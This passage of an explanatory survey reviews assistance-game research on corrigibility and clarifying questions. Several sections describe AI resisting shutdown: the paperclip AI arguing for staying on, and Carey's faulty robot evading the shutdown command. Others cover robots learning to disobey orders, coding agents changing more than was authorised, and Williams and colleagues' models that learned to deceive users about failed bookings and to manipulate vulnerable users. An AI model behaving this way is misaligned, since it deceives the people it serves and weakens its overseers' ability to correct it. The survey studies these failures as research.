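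Making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants can preserve its incentive to wait, but can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect on a robot that receives a noisy signal of a customer's preference. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

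### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows, plus her own preference. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

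| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The user then knows that a request means modern code, and she again approves only on the new system. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and their payoffs are identical.

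Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Yet giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit of her version number. When she sees the whole number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the plan that achieves it has the assistant run one of the two types of code without asking.

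Communication has similar effects. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. If it can send only a few different messages, allowing it one more can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues also consider what they think is a more realistic user, who doesn't work out what a request implies about the code. Giving such a user more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant could have a reason to withhold information from her.

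Measured by the game's payoffs, none of this bypassing harms the user. Garber and colleagues point out that it may still be a concern if the payoffs leave out some of what she cares about. They also keep the original game's assumption that asking is free. They note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original game's main results depend on this assumption.

### Obedience over time

A robot that works for the same owner for months will become more certain about many kinds of decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how this affects the robot's obedience. In each round of the paper's model, the human orders the robot to take an action, sometimes the wrong one, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The robot uses all her orders so far to estimate how much she cares about each feature of its possible actions, then picks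 the action that looks best.

Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that always obeys. They prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that it should obey every order only if the human never makes mistakes. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 features, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. A more erratic human taught it more slowly but eventually had more to gain from its disobedience.

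If the robot's model is correct, its owner would want this, because the robot learns to ignore her slips and still follows the orders she would stand by. But an observer can't tell whether the robot has learned to recognise her mistakes or has wrongly concluded that she is mistaken.

### The argument from fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that uncertainty about the goal cannot make an AI corrigible, because the AI will eventually have learned all it can. This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and reports Yudkowsky's exchange about it with Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

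The example there is an AI with a badly wrong goal. It wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but it doesn't know which colour that is. When people see what it is doing, they try to switch it off.

Suppose the AI has narrowed the right paperclip colour down to red or blue, with equal probability. It values a universe of paperclips in the right colour at 10 and one in the wrong colour at 0, so guessing is worth 5 on average. If it lets people switch it off, they will fill the universe with things they like, many of them in the right colour, an outcome it values at 6. Deferring is therefore better than guessing, but the AI can get 10 by staying on, finding out which colour people prefer, and then making the paperclips.

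The off-switch game has no move like this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, since the robot in their model can learn only from the human's decision. They write that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

The argument holds even if the AI never becomes certain. Yudkowsky says that an AI will stop exploring once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, and will then pursue the average of whatever goals are still possible. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still unsure.

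Making people's behaviour harder to interpret would not solve the problem. The AI defers only if it believes that what people do reflects its true goal, and in that case it can also learn the goal by watching them. If it thinks their behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it can't learn from them, but it also has no reason to let them take over.

### What the defenders reply

The most direct reply is that an AI that has learned the right goal needs no correction. If the household robot knows the papers are rubbish, and the owner reaches for the switch because she has mistaken them for her tax return, stopping the robot leaves her worse off. Russell adds that the goal does not have to be perfect. If an AI maximises a function that gives people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, they will probably still do far better than they would on their own.

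Russell also argues that staying on to observe is itself an action. An AI that is blocking a railway line or using scarce resources may do harm while it observes, so unless staying on is guaranteed to be harmless, it should also ask whether to stay on. This reply works if the answer could change the AI's mind. The paperclip AI already knows that people want it off, and every goal it considers possible favours staying on, so it would learn nothing from another veto.

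Deference could also serve as a stopgap. While an AI has a lot left to learn, it has a strong incentive to accept correction, and its designers could use that time to improve its model of people. A commenter on the forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that uncertainty about the goal matters only while there is still something to learn, but doesn't find fully updated deference a very compelling objection. But the stopgap lasts only while the AI has more to learn, and a more capable AI would learn faster. If it can also foresee that it will learn what it needs without its designers, it may stop deferring before it has finished learning.

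Yudkowsky accepts part of the first reply. He agrees that a rule that reliably learned human values would produce an AI that people could safely leave in charge, but he says that AI would still not let anyone switch it off or edit the rule. If the designers had left out one line of code, they could not add it later. The AI would resist whether it had learned the right goal or a wrong one, though it would be dangerous only if the goal was wrong.

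The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. Russell says the AI in the example can be certain of such a bad goal only if its designers gave zero prior probability to everything except paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values.

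### A goal with no prior probability

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Suppose the owner objects when the robot moves to throw out the papers, and her responses are wrong 10% of the time, independently. If the robot starts with a 1% probability that she needs the papers, each objection multiplies the odds by 9, and after three objections the probability is 88%. If the robot starts at zero, the probability will still be zero after a thousand objections, and the robot will treat all of them as mistakes.

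A designer can accidentally exclude the owner's true preferences from the robot's model by leaving out something she cares about. Suppose the model includes cleanliness and speed but not noise. When she tells the robot to put away the vacuum cleaner because the baby is asleep, no weighting of cleanliness and speed makes obeying the best action, so the robot keeps vacuuming, even if this is the first order she has given it.

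Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error. Robots whose models were missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Those with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but eventually learned to do as well as possible. This suggests that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

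They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, 10 in their simulation. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were all it knew about the human. The check uses the reward function that makes the order most probable, so the robot should agree with almost any order that some reward function in its model could justify. If the robot often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and the robot obeys every order from then on. In simulation, this improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

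Even if a robot starts by giving the true goal a fair probability, it may not identify that goal, because the human's actions may fit another goal as well. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can infer from a single action when every action that is best under the true goal is also best under a rival. Suppose the robot considers two explanations equally likely: its owner objects to its plan, or she is indifferent. If she objects, her only good choice is to switch it off. If she is indifferent, switching it off and leaving it on are equally good, and she picks one at random. When she switches it off, the probability that she objects rises by Bayes' rule from 50% to only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%, even though she has made no mistake.

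### A switch that does not depend on the model

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines how a programming error would affect a robot's off switch. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct and can tell the robot what to do. But there is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function has a plus sign where it should have a minus. A robot with this error values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action's 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human says.

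There is a 5% chance (0.1 × 0.5) that the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if the other 95% of cases all earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Giving the human a shutdown command changes nothing if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot expects to do better by continuing. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct.

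Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command. The human can first order the robot to take the safe action, then shut it down if it disobeys. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0 because the human shuts it down, so the average is 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the places where the command works if it can, and the average is then negative again. The designers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but a working robot would then shut itself down too and be useless.

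The test proposed by Milli and colleagues does not catch every error either. Carey imagines a robot that mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action. It watches the human repeatedly choose the good action, concludes that it has predicted her perfectly, and passes. When it starts acting on its own, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would pass the test and then ignore every instruction to stop.

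Carey therefore wants a shutdown mechanism that still works when most of the system is wrong. A small module, simple enough for its designers to verify rigorously, would watch for the shutdown command and override whatever the robot is doing. Even with a mistaken prior or reward function, the robot would need to have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system could quite feasibly be described within the assistance game, but does not construct one.

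## Asking in practice: tests with trained assistants

Most of the robots discussed so far are simple enough to analyse by hand. Researchers have also trained assistants that must learn what someone wants while helping them, in a building game and in ordinary conversation. Many of these assistants are language models, which usually have no explicit posterior over reward functions, so the theory fits some of them better than others.

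### Building a house without seeing the plan

Assistance games stayed small for years because planning under uncertainty about the goal takes so much computation. Earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

In this game, a human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Only the human can see the plan of the house. Whenever either of them places or breaks a block, both gain a point if the change brings the building closer to the plan and lose a point if it takes it further away. The assistant can't ask questions in words, so it has to learn from what the human builds and which of the assistant's blocks the human breaks.

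There are too many possible houses for any computer to store a separate probability for each, so the assistant uses a neural network that gives, for each location, a probability for each type of block. If the network gives stone a probability of 80% at an empty spot, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the probability is below 50%, the assistant does better to leave the spot empty until it has seen more. The network also predicts the human's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses both predictions to estimate the results of each possible move.

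Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It had to learn from the reward alone both to guess the plan and to act on its guesses. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. With several changes to help it, the PPO assistant built 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the simulated human's work from 200 actions to 158.

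One of the changes rewarded the PPO assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

The assistant also needed a realistic simulated human to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried one close to the Boltzmann-rational human of earlier sections, but it predicted real players' actions badly and worked far too fast. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. A model that only imitated recordings of five people finished 9%. The best model combined imitation with planning and finished 26%.

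They used this last model as the human to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained similarly to language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next. The other started with the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Human's actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
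| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would break the others itself. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained by full RLHF, which they found hard to apply because a single move, such as a step to the left, is difficult to rate by itself.

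The plan corresponds to θ in the assistance game. It exists before the first move and the assistant cannot change it, so the assistant has no incentive to steer the human towards an easier house. The test would be harder if the human decided on the roof only after seeing what the assistant had built.

### Why a chatbot answers instead of asking

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long a football match lasts, and half the people who ask this mean soccer while the other half mean American football. In the usual form of RLHF, raters read the conversation so far and compare possible next replies. An answer about soccer might score 0.5 because it helps half the users, while "Which kind of football?" might score 0 because it doesn't answer anyone. If the raters could see one more exchange, the question would score 1, minus a penalty for the effort of replying.

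Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models tend to pick one meaning of an ambiguous request and answer that. They trained small models on ratings from simulated users, who gave them only after replying to the model's question and seeing its final answer. The training used factual questions that people had typed into Google. When human annotators had found different correct answers to the same question, each answer represented a user who meant something different by it.

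The table gives the models' F1 scores, which measure how well their answers matched the ones the users expected, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models in the last two columns always asked a question first.

| Base model | Answers at once | Asks, trained on next-reply ratings | Asks, trained on ratings of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.4 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
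| Gemma | 21.4 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The difference between the last two columns supports the explanation, since only the ratings changed. The gain from asking at all is harder to interpret. Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with a single correct answer, where there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. But GPT-4 played the users in these tests and had access to the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded any reply that contained it, though the rest could still have given hints.

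Teaching a model when to ask was harder. Zhang and colleagues trained another version that could either ask or answer, and counted ties in favour of answering. With Llama 2, it asked 56% of the time. Its choices matched human judgements of whether a question was ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, hardly more than the 52.1% expected from asking at random at the same rate. It was better at identifying questions it could safely answer at once, with an accuracy of 61.9% against 55.4% for random choice.

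Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead by simulating the next few turns after each reply the model might give, with another language model playing the user. They then score the whole conversation. The score combines how well the result meets the user's goal, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote code at once and added steps nobody had requested, such as removing common words. The user objected, but the final code was still wrong. The trained model first asked which options the user wanted, and its code passed every test. The original model's reply scored higher on a reward for immediate helpfulness, while the question scored higher on a reward that included the next two or three turns.

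The trained model solved 13% of coding tasks and 16.5% of maths problems, compared with 11% and 12.5% for the same small model prompted to ask questions. Its interactivity rating improved much more, but training had rewarded this kind of rating, so the improvement is weaker evidence that the model had become more useful.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often models asked for clarification in a question-answering task they had not trained on.

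| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 16% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 53% | 28% |

The trained model was better than the original at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it still missed nearly half of the ambiguous ones and asked needlessly about more than a quarter of the clear ones. Whether that is better than GPT-4o's behaviour depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user and how much a needless question would annoy them.

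In a study where 201 participants wrote documents with an AI assistant, too many questions annoyed people. One participant complained that the model prompted to ask questions "asked me the same questions over and over". Participants who used the trained model finished 15.6% faster than those who used the prompted model and 10.4% faster than those who used the original model.

### Putting a value on a question

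A developer can also leave the model's training alone and have it estimate the value of a question before each reply. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat a conversation as an assistance game in which θ is a description in words of what the user wants. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model for every step:

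1. Suggest several things the user might mean, and weight each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. Draft some possible questions, and simulate how a user with one of those meanings would reply.
3. Revise the weights after each simulated reply, and draft the response the assistant would then give.
4. Score that response against the possible meanings, average the scores, and subtract the cost of reading and answering the question.

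The assistant asks only if the result is higher than the value of responding at once. REVOIR can also include a possible correction from the user when it calculates the value of responding at once. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a user means soccer, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and asking a question lowers the value by 0.1. Answering at once is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong answer, and the correction also lowers the value by 0.1, answering first is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. The assistant should then guess, provided a wrong guess does no lasting harm.

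Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on 2,000 ambiguous questions. With a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method they tried that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it. They also built a version that chose questions by information gain, as Handa and others did in 2024 for Bayesian preference elicitation with language models, and another that asked until its uncertainty was low enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the first answer was final, both versions were close to REVOIR in accuracy, and the information-gain version was slightly more accurate. But both asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. As with the ice cream in the empty freezer, many of the extra answers probably reduced uncertainty without improving the response much.

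In a second test, the assistant cooked in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR, which had examples of other users' preferences, satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. An earlier model trained to ask questions in this kitchen satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. The examples may explain this advantage, because without them REVOIR only matched that assistant, though it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

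Both tests used only simulated users. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only when asked together.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones. One test mixes a guessing game about 100 animals with diagnosing 15 diseases from real patients' chats, and a correct diagnosis earns ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The researchers compared their method with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's stated confidence is high enough. They tried nine settings of these rules at each cost and kept the best. The scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash were as follows.

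| Cost of each question | Best of the simpler rules | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

A developer who doesn't know the right setting in advance would do worse than the middle column, so the method's results at low costs are impressive. But in the last row, the best rule was never to ask. An agent with accurate estimates could have done the same, so the score below 0 suggests that this agent overestimated how much the answers would help.

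Its way of updating may be part of the reason. After each simulated answer, the language model outputs new probabilities directly instead of calculating them by Bayes' rule, so they may not average out to the old ones. If simulated answers make the model more confident than they should, its questions will look more valuable than they are. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, even though mistakes about diseases were more serious.

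### How often agents ask when nobody makes them

Without such methods, language models differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of office work, with instructions that left out information, and let them ask the user questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the task, by which time they might already have acted on a wrong guess.

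More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once they raised its reasoning effort above low. The model seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the request as it had first understood it.

A guess can do more damage when the agent controls a company's servers. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 2,208 versions of such tasks and checked whether the agents changed the wrong thing or more than the user had authorised. When details were missing, the agents mostly guessed rather than failing.

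The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study of real use, which found that on complex tasks the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. This doesn't show whether it asks the right questions.

Newer benchmarks try to measure this. *LHAW* (2026) calculates how much an agent's performance improves per question. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 100 software projects with incomplete requirements, and scores what they learn about the requirements separately from the code they write. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 incomplete software tasks to examine which missing details affect success most. It also considers whether users can answer the questions, since asking about even a crucial detail doesn't help if the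 user doesn't know the answer.

### Training on approval

A developer may want to train a model directly on users' ratings, which are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies, and had it talk to simulated users who gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

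They used four settings in which some users might approve of bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about a personal problem | Support for something harmful the user wants to do | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of the error, which the user can't see | Say the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
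| Advice about trying something harmful | A good experience if the user goes ahead | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise those users from what they had told it about themselves and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

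The obvious safeguards worked only partly. In the first setting, Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety training data, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behaviour hardly decreased. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but it then learned to make users doubt the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the model's scores were no different from before training.

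Williams and colleagues simulated their users, partly because experimenting on real people might have been unethical. They claim only that some real users might give similar ratings, not that the simulated users are typical, and they call the third setting unrealistic. For evidence from real people, they point to a study by Wen and others from the same period, in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

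*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at real conversations with Claude for signs that the model could disempower the people using it. In high-risk subject areas, the rate of such conversations tended to be higher in months when the subject was more popular. The study notes that this doesn't establish that users prefer those conversations, because other differences between the subjects could explain the pattern.

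### Which of this counts as rigging

The booking task is the test most like the case of the child who chose which parent to ask. The tool always fails, so an assistant can't satisfy a user who wants to travel, but it can talk her out of the trip and then easily satisfy her new goal of staying at home. Falsely claiming that the booking worked is a different failure, because the user's goal stays the same and the assistant misleads her about whether it has met that goal.

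When a user already wants encouragement to do something harmful, the model doesn't need to change her goal either. It gives her the encouragement, and the mistake is to measure success by her approval. A user who hasn't yet decided whether to try something harmful is more like Bob, whom an AI could turn into a believer in conspiracy theories, because the model helps create the experience she later uses to judge its advice.

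A learning process is riggable if the agent can shift what it expects to learn. Whether these processes are riggable depends on what the developer takes a thumbs up to mean, even though the training is the same either way. If approval is the whole goal, the goal is fixed, and the model is in the same position as the agent that maximised its teacher's smiles. If approval is supposed to reveal what the user wants, the process is riggable, because the model's own words help determine the answer.

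The models in these experiments also come to manipulate differently from the child, who knows what each parent will say and plans accordingly. Williams and colleagues' training just made replies that earned approval more likely, so manipulative replies could become more common without the model ever planning to change anyone's mind. When they had a trained model write out its reasoning, it sometimes described manipulating users, almost always as being for the users' own good. They caution that this text may not reflect how the model reached its reply.

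Christiano's argument doesn't cover this kind of training. The Bayesian agent he had in mind would know that a user who can't see the booking tool will approve whether or not the booking worked, so it would learn nothing from her approval.

Several of the assistants that learned to ask or to help were trained against a goal that existed before the conversation, such as the plan of a house or a list of correct answers. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models this way. One model would play a user with a written description of a task, and another would judge the outcome by that description. The assistant would not see the description, and it would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user unless it also fooled the judge. For programming, the description could include tests hidden from the user as well, so that the assistant would gain by finding bugs the user had missed. They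 have not yet tried this with a language model, and the method requires that someone can write down the user's goal before the conversation starts.
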